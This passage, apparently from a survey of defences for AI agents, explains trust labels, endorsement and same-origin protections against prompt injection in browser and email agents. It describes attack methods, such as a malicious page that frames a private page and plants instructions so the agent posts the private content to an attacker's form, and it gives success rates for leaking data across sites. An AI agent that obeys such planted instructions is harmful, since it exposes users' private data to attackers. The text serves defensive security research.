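A restricted answer limits what an attacker can say, but the attacker may still choose the answer. Several answers together can also carry more information, and twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to spell out any eight-digit account number. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a browser defence called UCM, which hides untrusted text from the main model but lets it read restricted answers such as numbers. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but attacks that used false data succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time, depending on the model, although the test had only six such scenarios.

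A user can also vouch for the data, which researchers call endorsement. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list of ten items. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, whereas approving each action would take ten separate approvals. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions in total across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

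Those figures assume that people stop every attack. Endorsing an email makes all of it trusted, including an eleventh item the user skimmed. In the office assistant's case, the thief's account number would become trusted, and the assistant would make the payment without asking again. Asking the user to endorse only the account number, after a phone call to the supplier, would be much safer. Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent shortcut for secrets, because whether the agent should share something depends on the recipient and the occasion.

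Software could also raise a document's label when a detector finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such judgements can weaken the guarantee. The agent would then treat any injection the detector missed as fully trusted.

### Correct labels on misleading text

Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed properly specified who assigns the first label. Assigning it is difficult even for ordinary email. Suppose a colleague forwards a stranger's invoice with the note "Please pay this". The mail server can confirm that the message came from the colleague, so if the company trusts its own staff, the software may label the entire message as trusted, including the stranger's part. The software could label the forwarded part separately, but mail programs often insert it as plain text, without reliably marking where it begins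 and ends. The same problem occurs when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, because most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted.

Even an accurate label shows only where data came from, so it can't reveal that a thief has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Trusted sources can also contain errors. If an employee updates the supplier list from a false email, the thief's account number becomes trusted, and every later payment to that supplier passes the check. The safety of the payment rule therefore depends on the procedure for changing the list.

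### Website boundaries

Browsers already use a kind of source label called the origin, which combines the protocol, host name and port in a page's address, such as https, www.example.com and 443. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read data from another, so a malicious page can't read the bank page open in the next tab. But people can still copy text from one site to another, and so can an agent that uses the browser as a person would. An attacker may get the agent to do this by planting instructions in a page. For this reason, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends thinking of each website as a separate trust zone.

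In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In their attack, a malicious page displays a private page from another site inside a frame. When the user asks for a summary, the agent encounters planted instructions to include the framed page and type the summary into a form, which then automatically submits it to the attacker.

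The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the attack to work if an injection succeeded, but the researchers didn't demonstrate a complete attack on those three. The attack also requires the private site to let other sites embed it in a frame, which limits the number of targets. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection but let their agents do less. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, reports that the least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited.

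In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. The agent first worked on a page with private details, such as a bank account, and then on a public page where an attacker had planted text. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written attacks, the browser BrowserOS copied the private details to the public page in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. Even with no attacker involved, it leaked private data every time it was asked to summarise a page that had a private page framed inside it and post the summary on the outer page.

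SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. In its developers' tests, this eliminated the violations and added about 2% to 6% to the running time. It also interrupts legitimate copying between sites, such as putting prices from several shops into one document.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which sets the boundary separately for each task. A gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent may read all of these origins, but may click and type on only some of them. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site writable. Text planted in the recipe could not then send the agent to the user's webmail. Chrome also hides frames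 from unlisted origins and limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since a made-up address can carry stolen data.

The first version tracked only the writable origins, and Parker gives no measured results. The design would also give little protection to an office assistant that works through a browser, because the invoice task requires both the webmail site and the bank. Chrome's separate requirement that the user confirm payments would protect it more.

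### Different labels within one page

Labelling data by origin is too coarse for many sites. A single shop page can contain the shop's own prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card. If the agent trusts the whole page, a review can trigger a purchase, but if it trusts none of the page, the user has to approve every click.

SPIDES, a system by Zverev and colleagues, has site operators label the parts of each page. On a shop's page, for example, the operator adds attributes to the code that mark the reviews as untrusted and restrict the card details to the user and the shop. The agent's model then receives the price as usual, but only variable names in place of the reviews and card details. The SPIDES team overlaps with the teams behind FIDES, Prudentia and Flowsh.

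SPIDES accepts these labels only from sites on the user's list of trusted sites, because an attacker could label a malicious page as trusted. On a listed site, any part without a label counts as trusted and public. This saves operators work, but if an operator forgets to label a comment section, strangers could influence the agent through it.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 attacks. For planted instructions, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the output of any model that has read them. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, which doesn't stop an agent from posting private details in a public comment on the same site. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of legitimate tasks, depending on the model. For three of the five models, the completion rate was about 5 to 11 percentage points lower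 than without a defense. It was slightly higher for one Claude Opus model and clearly higher for the other, partly because hiding private documents avoided some refusals. The estimated cost roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, and its security test assumed that the user always recognised an unsafe request. For the false account number, SPIDES would only warn the user that the number came from an untrusted source.

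### Who would have to adopt these labels

| Source of the label | Who has to act | What the agent still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Site origin | Browser makers | Who wrote each part of a page |
| Labels declared in the page | Site operators, and browser makers to enforce them | Whether the operator labelled everything correctly |
| Domain reputation | Whoever compiles the ratings, and the users or employers who rely on them | Who wrote a comment on a well-rated site |
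| Digital signature | Publishers to sign, software makers to check, and someone to confirm who owns each key | Whether the signed text is true |

Origin-based labels are the easiest to adopt because a few companies make most browsers. Declared labels require far more people to cooperate, and site operators gain little from adding them before browsers use them. Zverev and colleagues compare adding declared labels to describing a page for screen readers, which many sites already do.

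Public databases of domain reputation can supply a first draft of the list of trusted sites. However, a site's high rating doesn't cover comments that strangers post there, and a small supplier's new website may have no rating. Leaving a site off the list can also be dangerous, because SPIDES assumes that users have accounts only on listed sites. If a user's bank is missing, SPIDES treats the account details as public and applies weaker checks to actions there.

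A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular text. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the text has changed. A signature can stay with a document when a colleague forwards it, so the software could confirm that Hill Supplies issued an invoice even if it arrived in somebody else's email. But every supplier would have to sign its invoices, and a small company can't make them do that. The company can mark its own supplier list as trusted and its mailbox as untrusted without anyone else's help.
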